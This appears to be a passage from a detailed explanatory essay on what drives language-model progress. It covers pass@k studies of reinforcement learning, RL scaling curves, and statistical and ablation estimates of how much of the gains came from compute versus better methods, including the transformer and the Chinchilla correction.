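As with instruction tuning, researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning teaches a model to solve new problems or only makes it more consistent on problems it could already solve occasionally. An ordinary test score can't distinguish between the two because it rises either way.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, used a measure called pass@k. It gives a model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt is right. If the model succeeds on a fraction p of its attempts, the chance of at least one success is:

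pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

Invented figures for a test with two problems show how the choice of k can reverse a comparison:

| | Success per attempt, problem A | Success per attempt, problem B | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 2% | 3.5% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

After the training, the model is far more useful to someone who wants one answer, but it can no longer solve problem B.

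Yue and colleagues found that models trained with reinforcement learning did better than their base models with one attempt at a problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. This held in mathematics, programming and problems with pictures. On Minerva, a set of mathematics and science problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about 9 points at 128 attempts. In another run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts fell.

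Lucky guesses could help the base models, since a wrong method sometimes produces the right number. The researchers therefore read the solutions to the hardest school mathematics problems that the base model had solved. For 24 of 25 problems, at least one solution used a valid method. The pattern was the same in programming, where guessing is nearly useless because the code has to pass every test.

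The researchers also found that the base model assigned a high probability to solutions written by the trained model, which suggests that the base model could have written them itself. That check covered only two problems, so it adds little. In a more informative comparison with distillation, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on R1's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. Post-training can therefore widen the range of problems a model can solve, although the reinforcement learning they examined did not.

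The main experiments used models with at most 32 billion parameters, and many of the mathematics models were trained on two fairly easy datasets. Generating 32 answers per question during training, instead of 8, slightly improved the model's results when it was allowed many attempts. The researchers left open whether much more training would eventually make a model surpass its base model.

In ProRL, a 2025 study, Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model for about 2,000 steps on a mixture of reasoning tasks, with extra measures to keep its answers varied. Khatri and colleagues' summary says the model found solution strategies beyond those of its base, which suggests that reinforcement learning can teach new ones. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) makes a similar claim for training that presents problems in a planned order.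 That is plausible given how the group average works, because practice on easier problems could improve the model until some of its 16 answers to a harder problem are right.

Both sides may be correct about the runs they examined. Short training on narrow problems mostly improves abilities the model already has, while longer training on varied problems may add new ones. But ProRL used a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which has more left to learn than a frontier model, so its results are limited evidence about the largest systems.

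The dispute also depends on how many attempts a model can make before a correct answer no longer counts as evidence of ability. Yue and colleagues acknowledge that with an astronomical number of attempts, even random tokens would include a correct proof. They argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic limit, which seems fair when a program can check the answers. But a user who can't tell which of 1,024 answers is right gets very little benefit from the base model's ability.

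### How the gains scale

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding out how scores respond to more reinforcement learning. A power law of the kind used for loss fitted their results poorly. They got better results from an S-shaped curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then flattens:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

R is the share of correct answers after training with compute C, and R₀ is the share at the start. A is the ceiling, M is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is. Suppose a model starts at 20%, has a ceiling of 60%, and B is 2, close to the paper's value for its best method. The model reaches 40% at compute M and 56% at three times M, but going from there to ten times M adds less than 4 points, bringing it to 59.6%.

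A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning on an 8-billion-parameter model correctly predicted the next 50,000. That forecast covered only a doubling of compute, while the one that held for GPT-3 covered a hundredfold increase. Each curve also applies to only one model and one set of problems. Patel overlooked this work when he told Dario Amodei in February 2026 that reinforcement learning had no publicly known scaling law. He was right to the extent that nobody had published a law that also covered model size and data.

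Khatri and colleagues found that changing the reinforcement-learning method moved the ceiling, the score at which their fitted curve levels off. In one comparison, computing the network's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. If the fitted curve is right, more compute under the old settings could not have closed that gap. Some methods that led in short runs also fell behind in long ones. But the best recipe combined only existing techniques, and removing any one of them barely changed the ceiling. A larger pretrained model helped more, overtaking the 8-billion-parameter model's final score with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

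Amodei told Patel that scores are log-linear in training time, so each tenfold increase in training adds about the same number of points, and that Anthropic sees this on a wide variety of tasks. The middle of an S-curve looks like a straight line when compute is on a logarithmic scale, so an S-curve and a log-linear trend could both fit the same model. Amodei also expects training on a broader range of tasks to produce more general skill, as training on broader text did between GPT-1 and GPT-2.

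Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, agrees that scores rise by a steady amount with each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, but argues that the amount is small. By his reading of two charts in OpenAI's announcement of o1, 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised the AIME score from about 33% to 66%, while letting the model reason for 100 times as long raised it from about 20% to 80%. Each tenfold increase therefore added roughly 15 points for reinforcement learning and 30 for longer reasoning. At that rate, going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000 times the compute. A later OpenAI chart supports this estimate, showing a rise from about 26% to 88% over a 10,000-fold increase.

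Developers could accept such a poor return on compute because they had started with almost no reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning uses 1% as much compute as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by about 9%. Once the two use equal amounts, another tenfold increase makes the total 5.5 times as large. A chart from Elon Musk's company xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached equal amounts by July 2025. That October, Ord concluded that developers had almost exhausted their ability to scale up reinforcement learning without greatly increasing total compute.

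Ord's estimate rests on one contest and on charts with no numbers on the compute axis. It also assumes that methods stay as they are. *DeepSearch* (2025) brought back tree search, a technique DeepSeek had abandoned, and reports training a 1.5-billion-parameter model 72 times more efficiently than an earlier model of that size. That figure may be too high, because the results list the new training as 50 additional steps, and the comparison may leave out the compute used in the steps before them. But even a much smaller gain would change Ord's estimate. Four months after Ord wrote, Amodei reported that the gains had continued.

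### GPT-5 against GPT-4.5

Two OpenAI models from 2025 offer a rough test of whether total training compute determines which model is better. GPT-4.5 came from a very large pretraining run. GPT-5, released that August, was the stronger model, but Epoch AI estimated in September that it had probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has not published the training compute for either model.

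The model with more compute did worse, which should not have happened if methods had stayed the same. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), an analysis from an AI safety organisation written before GPT-5 came out, helps explain why. It describes GPT-4.5 as better than OpenAI's other models in many respects but probably not well trained by reinforcement learning, which is awkward to do on so large a model. On this reading, OpenAI got better results from a smaller model by moving compute from pretraining to a later stage of training, where it improved performance more.

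That gain came from better methods, but they did not replace compute. OpenAI had already reported using ten times as much reinforcement learning for o3 as for o1, its previous major reasoning model. Ord thinks GPT-5's results are consistent with another tenfold increase, because o3 has to write about three times as much to match GPT-5. GPT-5 can also use far more compute on a hard question than GPT-4.5 did, which a count of training compute doesn't include. Over many millions of questions, GPT-5 may use more compute in total than GPT-4.5, even though it took less to train.

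It is also unclear how much compute the reinforcement learning stage now takes. Redwood Research guessed that o3's used about as much as GPT-4's pretraining, while Ord thought the amount was much smaller. The model also needs tasks to practise on, each with a way to check the answer, and these are neither compute nor an idea in the usual sense. People may have built many of o3's tasks by hand. Redwood Research treats large projects of this kind as a data cost, because a developer has to keep paying for more tasks but can reuse a better algorithm for free.

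Developers disclose too little about how they divide their compute for anyone to repeat this test with confidence on 2026 models. Amodei said in February that pretraining was still producing gains at Anthropic and that reinforcement learning was adding to them, so recent models probably depend on growth in both.

### An idea that opened a place to scale

Hardly any part of the method was new. Yue and colleagues trace this family of algorithms to Ronald Williams's 1992 work and credit Lambert and colleagues with using verifiable rewards on language models in 2024. DeepSeek had also published the group average in 2024, and it mainly avoids the need for a second network. An older algorithm did nearly as well when DeepSeek tuned it carefully. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms and found only small differences.

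The discovery was that a strong pretrained model would develop long, effective reasoning if training rewarded only the right answer and the required format. The insight was mostly in judging which known method to scale. It was still a real advance, since the R1 team also tried rewarding individual steps and searching over continuations, and neither worked. It is harder to say how rare the insight was. The Chinese company Moonshot described its own reasoning model, Kimi k1.5, in the same month as R1, but o1 had already shown that the approach could work.

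The order of events also favours the idea, because developers greatly increased the compute they used for reinforcement learning only after they knew that the method worked. R1-Zero's reinforcement learning used little compute compared with its pretraining, so the amount of compute used in that stage can't explain its results. But the method also depended on the compute already used for pretraining. Without training on trillions of tokens first, the model would have produced too few right answers to learn from. Removing either the reward method or the large pretrained model would have eliminated most of R1-Zero's gain.

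## What do statistical studies credit to compute and to better methods?

Like R1-Zero, most advances since 2017 have combined new methods with a lot of compute, and case studies can't show how much each contributed overall. Several researchers have therefore tried to estimate the contributions from past models' training compute, release dates and test scores. The share they credit to compute ranges from nothing to more than the whole gain, largely because they were answering different questions.

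### How to infer progress from old models

The simplest approach is to pick a score and find the least training compute any model had needed to reach it by each date. If that was 10²³ FLOP at the start of 2023 and 10²² at the start of 2025, the required compute fell tenfold in two years, or about 3.2-fold a year. This approach needs few assumptions, but the result often depends on a handful of models. In a post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho, who led two of the studies discussed below, gives the example of GPT-5, which came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, the required compute would fall 240-million-fold in a year.

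The result also depends on the target score a study chooses. Old designs can reach an easy target with a little more compute, which makes better methods look unimportant, but they might need an enormous amount to reach a hard one, which makes methods seem to explain nearly everything. In image recognition, Epoch AI found that the estimated pace of progress could differ about tenfold between an easy target and a hard one.

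The other approach is to fit a formula to many models at once, relating performance to compute, date and sometimes developer. This uses much more of the data, but the researcher has to assume the shape of the relationship. The effects of compute and methods are also hard to separate, because developers increased their compute and improved their methods in the same years. Separating them would be impossible if every old model were small and every new one large, so the estimates depend heavily on exceptions, such as small models trained with recent methods.

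### A halving every eight months

*Algorithmic progress in language models*, a 2024 study by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, applies the second approach to text prediction. The team collected results for more than 400 language models from about 200 papers and tested 25 models itself. The results measure how well each model predicts Wikipedia articles or the Penn Treebank, an older collection of mostly newspaper text. Only 231 models, dating from 2012 to 2023, had all the information the team needed, and the main analysis used at most three from any one paper.

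They started from the scaling law behind Chinchilla, which has separate terms for model size and training data, and allowed both to become more effective over time:

L = E + A / (N × gᵗ)^α + B / (D × hᵗ)^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and t is the number of years since a reference date. E is the irreducible loss, and A, B, α and β are constants. The factors g and h are the yearly gains in parameter and data efficiency. If h is 3, a model trained on 100 billion tokens gets as much from its data as a model from the year before got from 300 billion. Compute is proportional to N × D, so the compute needed for a given loss falls by a factor of g × h each year.

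The team tried about 90 variants of this formula and tested how well each predicted models left out of the fitting. Their main estimate is that the compute needed for a given loss halved about every eight months. Their preferred variant gave 8.4 months in the first version of the paper, from March 2024, and 6.1 months in the later conference version, where the median across variants was 7.5 months. The published 90% interval runs from about 2 to 22 months. Halving every eight months means that required compute falls 2.8-fold a year, and the interval corresponds to a yearly fall of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold.

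If better methods halve the compute needed for a given level of performance every 7.5 months, nine years of them are equivalent to about a 22,000-fold increase in compute. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same period, 2014 to 2023, according to the paper's text, or 17 million-fold according to its chart. Because the two effects multiply, the usual way to compare them is by their logarithms. A factor of 22,000 is 4.3 powers of ten and 17 million is 7.2, so compute accounts for 7.2 of the total 11.6, or 62%. With the million-fold figure, its share is 58%. The researchers warn that the 22,000 figure is an extrapolation, and that they never saw a gain of even 10,000-fold between actual models in their data.

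They also divided the credit with Shapley values, averaging over the orders in which the changes could have happened. This time they looked at the fall in perplexity, the number of equally likely tokens a model is in effect choosing between. These are the published results for four pairs of models:

| From | To | More parameters and data | Better methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent network (2012) | LSTM (2016) | 57% | 44% |
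| Recurrent network (2012) | GPT-3 | 76% | 24% |
| LSTM (2016) | GPT-3 | 90% | 10% |
| Transformer (2018) | GPT-3 | 93% | 7% |

(Some rows don't add up to 100% because of rounding.) The paper summarises its results as 60 to 95% for compute and 5 to 40% for algorithms. The share for methods shrinks in the later comparisons partly because developers began to increase compute much faster around 2018. The formula also assumes that methods improve at a steady rate, so their estimated contribution depends on the number of years between two models, not on what the developers changed. The table therefore can't show whether the step from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3 involved many new ideas or hardly any.

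### What the transformer was worth

To estimate the transformer's value, the team added a constant to the formula that lowers the predicted loss of every transformer by the same proportion. The published estimate is 5.4%. Because loss falls so slowly with compute in this fit, an older design would need 9.6 times the compute to match a transformer, with a 90% interval of 4.3 to 34.5. The first version of the paper gave 7.2 times. Either figure equals nearly two years of progress at the average rate, or about a fifth of the gain from methods since 2014.

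The 2024 study estimates that switching from LSTMs to transformers gave an average 9.6-fold gain on text prediction, though Gundlach and colleagues report its estimate as 60-fold. The larger number probably comes from the study's discussion of Hernandez and Brown, who found that, on one translation test, a 2017 transformer matched a 2014 recurrent translator with 61 times less compute.

The average could easily be too low. The team didn't control for passage length, and transformers have their largest advantage on long passages. They also point out that the transformer may have made it practical to use more compute. If so, some of the gain that the formula assigns to compute would not have happened without the transformer.

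### Eight hundred models and one exam

Text prediction is a poor guide to what users get from a model, so later studies use exams and other tests of ability. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They compared the models' scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the multiple-choice exam MMLU, after correcting for lucky guesses. Their formula is:

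ln(y / (1 − y)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(C) + period + developer + remainder

Here y is the share of correct answers, so y / (1 − y) is the odds of a correct answer, and C is the training compute. The period term is the same for all models released at about the same time, and the developer term is the same for all of one company's models. The remainder is specific to each model. Ten times the compute adds 0.79 to the logarithm of the odds, which would raise a score from 50% to 69%.

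Dividing any other term by 0.79 converts it into powers of ten of compute. The period term is 0.69 higher for models from the last period, which began in July 2024, than for models from the first, which ended in September 2023. Dividing 0.69 by 0.79 gives 0.88 powers of ten, so progress shared by the whole field was equivalent to using 7.5 times the compute. The midpoints of the two periods are about 19 months apart, so the gain was roughly 3.5-fold a year, close to the 2024 estimate.

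Mertens and colleagues then compared the best model in the first period, Meta's Llama 2 70B, with the best in the last, GPT-4.5. The score rose from 30.2% to 84.6%, while estimated training compute grew about 5,000-fold. They divide the rise in log-odds as follows:

| Cause | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|
| More training compute | +2.9 |
| Progress shared by all developers | +0.7 |
| Advantage of OpenAI over Meta | +0.3 |
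| Particular to the two models | −1.3 |
| Total, after rounding | +2.5 |

By this calculation, extra compute alone would have raised the score by more than it actually rose. The paper's headline figure, that compute explains 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, comes from a related calculation that divides up each top model's performance rather than the change between models. It attributes 77% of Llama 2 70B's performance and 88% of GPT-4.5's to compute.

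The 5,000-fold increase is the weakest number in this argument. It relies on an outside estimate of 10²⁷·⁶ FLOP for GPT-4.5, about 200 times the usual estimate for GPT-4. The growth also looks larger because it is measured from Llama 2 70B. GPT-4 came out in March 2023, within the study's first period, and used about 25 times as much compute as that model. If the comparison began with GPT-4, and GPT-4.5 had used a tenth of the estimated amount, compute would have grown only 20-fold. On a logarithmic scale, compute would then account for about 60% of the combined growth from compute and the 7.5-fold shared progress, compared with 81% for a 5,000-fold increase.

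The −1.3 in the table is a reason to doubt the estimate of GPT-4.5's compute. The model performed about as well as expected for one trained with a fortieth of that amount. OpenAI may have trained an inefficient model, but an overestimate of its compute would produce the same result. Mertens and colleagues acknowledge the uncertainty. When they repeated the analysis without any models whose compute figures came from this source, compute was still the main cause of frontier gains.

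The figure for shared progress also depends heavily on which models are included. Applying the same conversion to the study's separate results for 122 models from major developers gives a compute-equivalent gain of only about 2.2, too uncertain to distinguish from no progress. For the 61 largest of those models, it gives about 51. Extra compute raised scores more slowly in that group, so the same improvement over time is equivalent to more compute. With so few models, neither the 51 nor the lower share for compute that it implies is reliable, but the result shows how much a compute-equivalent gain depends on the estimated benefit of compute.

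The study covers little of the period in which developers trained models to reason. Its data end in March 2025, and it leaves out ten reasoning models because nobody had recorded how much compute they used to produce answers. The researchers counted pretraining compute and added fine-tuning tokens where developers had disclosed them. When they included the reasoning models as a check, scale explained less of frontier progress but was still the largest cause.

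### Smaller models with the same score

Methods mattered far more for models below the frontier. Mertens and colleagues found that, among major developers, the smallest amount of compute used to score at least 15% fell 50-fold over the period studied. Shared progress and company-specific advantages contributed about equally to that drop. When the researchers included small developers, the drop was about 8,000-fold.

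Some of that saving probably came from compute that the study didn't count. The model at the end of the 50-fold comparison is Minitron 4B, which Nvidia made by shrinking a larger model and training it on the larger model's outputs. The recorded compute, 10²¹·⁴ FLOP, corresponds to only about 100 billion training tokens, so it can't include the original training of the larger model. A company that already has a large model can produce Minitron with little additional compute, but the saving would be much smaller for a company starting from nothing.

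Companies also differed widely in how efficiently they used compute. By this measure, Microsoft's models did as well as models from small developers that used 60 times the compute, while DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Efficiency varied widely within companies too. After allowing for release date and developer, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency did as well as a model at the 10th percentile would with 41 times the compute. On a mathematics test the gap was 186-fold.

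Some of these differences must come from specialised training or errors in the compute figures, so better ideas don't explain all of the 41-fold gap. But if most of it is real, a developer that knows how to train an efficient model still can't do so every time. The variation also makes it risky to infer a method's value from one successful model.

### Why the shares differ

These studies can give very different shares for compute even when they use the same data:

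| Question | Share credited to compute |
|---|---|
| How much of the growth in effective compute from 2014 to 2023 was physical compute? | 58–62% |
| How much of the fall in perplexity from the 2018 transformer to GPT-3 came from more parameters and data? | 93% |
| How much of the growth in effective compute from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 was physical compute, leaving aside company and model differences? | 81% |
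| How much of the rise in the top MMLU-Pro score can extra compute account for? | more than 100% |
| How much of the variation in scores among all 809 models does compute explain? | 32% |
| How much of the saving at a fixed score came from using more compute? | none |

The last answer follows from the question, since a saving in compute can't come from using more of it. Likewise, the 32% describes differences among all kinds of models, including many small ones from different developers and with different specialisations. If every model in the study had used the same amount of compute, compute would have explained none of the variation, however much it helped.

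Dividing credit by logarithms treats compute and methods evenly, but it can make the smaller factor look dispensable. A 7.5-fold gain from methods gets only 19% of the credit when compute grew 5,000-fold. Without that gain, though, effective compute at the end would have been 87% lower. To make up the difference, a developer would have had to pay for 7.5 times as much compute in a training run that is already one of the most expensive in the world.

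The shares also depend on the field. For image recognition, Epoch AI credits about 45% of progress to compute, 45% to algorithms and 10% to more data. The 2024 study found a much less even split for most of its language comparisons, although both studies used Shapley values and similar formulas. Language models may have depended more on scale because developers increased their compute so quickly after 2018.

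### How fast do methods improve?

A yearly rate avoids some of these problems because it doesn't require dividing credit between compute and methods. Researchers' estimates of the rate still differ by a factor of ten or more.

In 2025 Dario Amodei guessed that better methods were multiplying the value of compute by about 4 a year. He contrasted this with a 2020 estimate of 1.68 a year, which matches Hernandez and Brown's finding that the compute needed for image recognition halved every 16 months. AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes disputes the higher figure in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Seven years of work on transformers at that rate would have produced a 16,000-fold gain. Even if the rate was lower at first, Byrnes thinks Amodei's view implies a gain of at least 3,000-fold, and he finds that far too high.

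Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some improvements twice. Suppose a company doubles its number of chips, but connecting them is so difficult that it can use only 40% of their capacity, down from 60%. Its engineers then raise the share back to 60%. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold gain from better methods and multiply it by the doubling in chips, for a threefold total gain. But it is using only twice as much compute as before. Byrnes admits that he has never trained a language model and that Amodei knows far more than he does. But his objection holds for anyone who combines Amodei's figure with separate estimates of compute growth, because Amodei was counting ways to run models more efficiently on the hardware as well as changes to the models.

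Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to get around the short life of individual tests, which become too easy within a year or two. They combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale of capability. They then assumed that a model's capability depends on its compute and the quality of its methods:

capability = k × ln(C) + b

Here k is the benefit of compute and b is the quality of the methods and data. To estimate k, they compared models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama. Meta trained each generation with a single recipe, so this is a sensible way to avoid mistaking better methods for the effect of compute. The average k was 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297 / 0.168), or about 6, each year.

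k is very uncertain because each generation has only four models. Llama 2 gives a yearly factor of 4 and Llama 3.1 gives 20, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the best methods rather than the highest capability, the central estimate was 9. They assumed that k stays the same when methods improve, so they could not detect improvements whose benefit depends on scale.

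The same study suggests that methods mattered about as much as compute. Capability at the frontier rose by about 0.55 units a year, and better methods would have added about 0.3 units, or 54% of the total, with no growth in compute. But methods could have contributed anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5 units, or from under 20% to about 90% of the total.

The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), a post from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the risks of advanced AI. It tracks the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached each of several capability levels with the least compute. The compute required fell 16-fold a year by the median result and 60-fold by a weighted average. The post forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2- to 200-fold.

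These figures describe catch-up, the falling cost of matching what an earlier model could already do. Distillation can make it much cheaper to match last year's best model but may do much less to improve this year's. Developers can also train for a benchmark more easily once it is well known, which can make later models look more efficient than they are in ordinary use.

In a 2026 post for Epoch AI, Anson Ho guessed that required compute was falling about 10-fold a year once post-training is included, with an 80% range of 2- to 50-fold. He said the guess might change from day to day, and he found it hard to reconcile with the history of the models. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so a 10-fold annual gain would make DeepSeek-V3 about a million times more efficient, although the two designs don't look that different.

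| Source | Fall in required compute per year | Range | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | about 3-fold | 1.5 to 64 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 |
| Amodei | about 4-fold | none given | Includes efficient use of hardware |
| Ho and colleagues | about 6-fold | 1 to 50 | Frontier models on many benchmarks |
| Anson Ho's guess | about 10-fold | 2 to 50 | All training, including post-training |
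| MIRI | about 20-fold | 2 to 200 | Catch-up to existing capabilities |

### A possible ninefold error

The 2024 study assumed that every developer's methods were equally good at any given date. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) argues that this assumption could seriously distort the study's results, because developers choose how much data and compute to use after seeing how well their methods work.

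The error could make progress in methods look too slow or too fast. If the companies with the best methods also use the most data, the formula credits data with what the methods did, and progress in methods looks too slow. But a company with better methods may be able to lead the market with less data, while a weaker rival uses more to keep up. Extra data then seems to do little, so the formula credits more of the fall in loss to the passage of time, and progress in methods looks too fast. In Whitfill's simulations, where the true rate of data-efficiency progress was 45% a year, the estimate was 16.5% in a case of the first kind and 93% in a case of the second. He warns that the exact sizes depend on his assumptions.

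He has one piece of evidence that the 2024 estimate is too high. In experiments that hold methods fixed, the exponent for training data, β in the formula above, is about 0.37, but the 2024 study estimated it at about 0.04. The study calculates the rate of progress by dividing by this exponent, so an exponent nine times too small would make the rate about nine times too high. Better methods would then hardly matter, because required compute would halve every six years instead of every eight months, a fall of only about 11% a year.

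Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, since the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. For example, most variants of the 2024 formula left out the irreducible loss, which makes loss appear less responsive to data. That would lower the exponent without necessarily changing the rate of progress. The team reported that including the irreducible loss made little difference to their halving times. Anson Ho nevertheless called the critique potentially devastating to his own paper. The best remedy would be experiments that vary compute and methods separately, as Gundlach and colleagues did on a small scale.

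A direct comparison makes the ninefold correction hard to believe for recent models. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, released in 2025, used about as much training compute as GPT-3 but scored much higher on MMLU. In the post for Epoch AI, Ho used the scores of earlier GPT models to estimate how much more compute GPT-3's methods would have needed to match its score. He estimated 2 to 5 times more for each year between the models, or 37 to 4,300 times more over the whole period. If the compute needed had halved every six years, the total would be less than 2 times.

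This is only one pair of models, and the comparison has errors in both directions. The earlier GPT models improved in method as well as size, so their scores exaggerate the benefit of compute and make the estimate too low. On the other hand, gpt-oss-20b reasons before it answers, and OpenAI may have trained it partly on the outputs of larger models. Its training compute doesn't include the compute used for that reasoning or for those larger models. Better-chosen training text can also raise MMLU scores without improving loss as much, so the comparison doesn't show that the 2024 estimate was right about text prediction. But the comparison would be very hard to reconcile with a total gain of less than 2.

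Estimates of how fast methods improved are uncertain enough to change whether compute or methods gets more credit. The 2024 study cites a doubling of training compute every six months, or fourfold growth a year. If methods improved twofold a year, compute would get 67% of the credit on a logarithmic scale. At fourfold the two would get equal credit, and at tenfold compute would get 38%. The claim that ideas mattered as much as compute is therefore plausible if "ideas" includes better training data, which none of these studies can reliably separate from better algorithms.

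## Did the gains come from many ideas, a few ideas or better data?

The statistical studies treat all the progress that compute can't explain as a single quantity, the improvement in methods. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* questions whether this improvement came from a steady supply of new algorithms. Most of it might be better training data, and much of the measured gain might come from scaling up a few old changes. Testing either possibility takes experiments that change one thing at a time.

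### Taking a transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues ran ablations, experiments that remove or revert one component to see what it contributed. They took a transformer with 3.6 million parameters, put back an older version of one part, and retuned the learning rate, which sets the size of each adjustment to the parameters. They measured how much more compute the model needed to reach a loss of 5.3. That is an easy target, equivalent to guessing the next token from 200 equally likely options, compared with about 6 for GPT-3.

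Most of the changes made little difference. The largest gain, 1.87 times, came from moving the normalisation step from the end of each block to the start. Replacing an older optimiser (the rule that turns prediction errors into parameter adjustments) with AdamW, now the usual choice, gave a gain of 1.67 times, and a newer way of marking word positions gave 1.44 times. Changing how the learning rate falls during training gave less than 5%.

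These figures also can't be multiplied together to get the total gain. When the team reverted four changes at once, the product of the separate estimates was 3.55 times, but the measured gain was 1.33 times. For the step from an LSTM to a modern transformer, the product was 21.7 times and the measured gain was 7.9 times. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would run worse than in a Model T. An old part performs badly in a new network partly because it doesn't fit, so each ablation overstates what the new part added. The size of this effect is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs, instead of curves fitted to many runs, gives a gain of 2.7 times for the four changes.

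The team then included published estimates for improvements it hadn't tested: 2 for mixture-of-experts, 3 for better datasets and 1.6 for better ways of splitting text into tokens. Multiplying these by the 7.9 gives a gain of about 76. The 2024 study by Ho and colleagues had estimated a gain of 22,000 over roughly the same period, which leaves a factor of about 290 unexplained.

### How one switch can look like steady progress

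Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain by training models of different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the modern transformer at the small end of their range, and 29 times as much at the large end. The gap grows because the transformer's loss falls more steeply with compute.

The growth follows from the scaling law. Suppose the old method, with compute C, and the new one, with compute K, have these reducible losses:

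old: A × C^(−a)  new: B × K^(−b)

The new method has the steeper slope, so b is larger than a. Setting the two losses equal gives the compute the new method needs to match the old one:

K = constant × C^(a/b)

The compute-equivalent gain is C/K, so it grows as C^(1 − a/b). The LSTM's exponent of 0.067 and the 0.089 that Gundlach and colleagues fitted for a transformer in the style of 2017 have a ratio of 0.75. The gain therefore grows as the old method's compute to the power 0.25, and 10,000 times more compute multiplies it by 10. Starting from an invented gain of 10, the figures run as follows:

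| Compute with the old method | Compute with the new method | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ FLOP | 10¹⁵ FLOP | 10 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP | 10¹⁸ FLOP | 100 |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²¹ FLOP | 1,000 |

The middle column shows the compute that developers pay for. The gain over the LSTM grows as the cube root of that compute, so a thousandfold increase in compute raises the gain tenfold. If developers quadruple their compute each year, the gain grows by about 59% a year. Anyone who measured progress against the LSTM would attribute that growth to better algorithms, even if nobody had changed the algorithm since the switch.

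*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, an analysis by the research organisation Forethought, includes an earlier version of the team's figures. In that version, methods improved 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 for developers who kept increasing their compute, but 155-fold for a developer who stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP throughout. Nearly all of the 155-fold improvement came from replacing the LSTM.

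### Correcting the recipe for model size

The other large improvement that depends on scale was the Chinchilla correction, in which Hoffmann and colleagues revised Kaplan and colleagues' advice on how to divide compute between model size and training data. The revised advice works out to about 20 training tokens per parameter, while GPT-3 was trained on fewer than two.

Hoffmann's fitted formula, with N for parameters and D for training tokens, shows what was wrong with that:

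L = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

For GPT-3, the term for size is 0.06 and the term for text is 0.25, so most of the avoidable loss came from having too little text. Making the model larger could only reduce the 0.06. A model with 32 billion parameters trained on 640 billion tokens would have terms of 0.11 and 0.20, which add up to the same total, and would take about 40% of the compute.

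The mistake came from the small size of the original experiments. In 2024 Porian and colleagues reproduced the old recipe and traced the error to three details. Kaplan's team hadn't counted the compute used by the network's last layer, had raised the learning rate too slowly at the start of training for small models, and hadn't adjusted the optimiser's settings to each model's size. The first is the easiest to follow. The last layer needs a row of numbers for each token in the vocabulary, which comes to nearly a third of the parameters in the smallest GPT-2 but under half a percent in GPT-3. As models grow, the part that Kaplan's team counted therefore grows faster than the whole, and the best model size appeared to rise faster with compute than it really did. (Hoffmann and colleagues had blamed the way the learning rate fell during training, but Porian and colleagues found that this mattered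 little.)

By Gundlach and colleagues' formula, the correction cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 1.2 at 10²⁰ FLOP, but by 3.7 at 1.3 × 10²², their figure for a large training run in 2023. Steven Byrnes suggests in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* that the error lasted two years because it wasted little compute until training runs became very large, and because finding it took an expensive series of large runs. The formula probably overstates the actual savings. It assumes that the old recipe, at GPT-3's compute, would use about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but GPT-3 itself was much less lopsided.

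### The reconstructed total

Gundlach and colleagues extended their fitted curves to 2023 and combined the gains:

| Change | Gain at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP | Share of the total in logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 | 72% |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla recipe | 3.7 | 16% |
| Improvements that don't depend on scale | 2.6 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 | 100% |

Two changes thus make up 88% of the reconstructed gain. The total has changed between versions of the paper, but the abstract still gives 6,930, as does the version that Gundlach and colleagues presented at the ICML conference in 2026.

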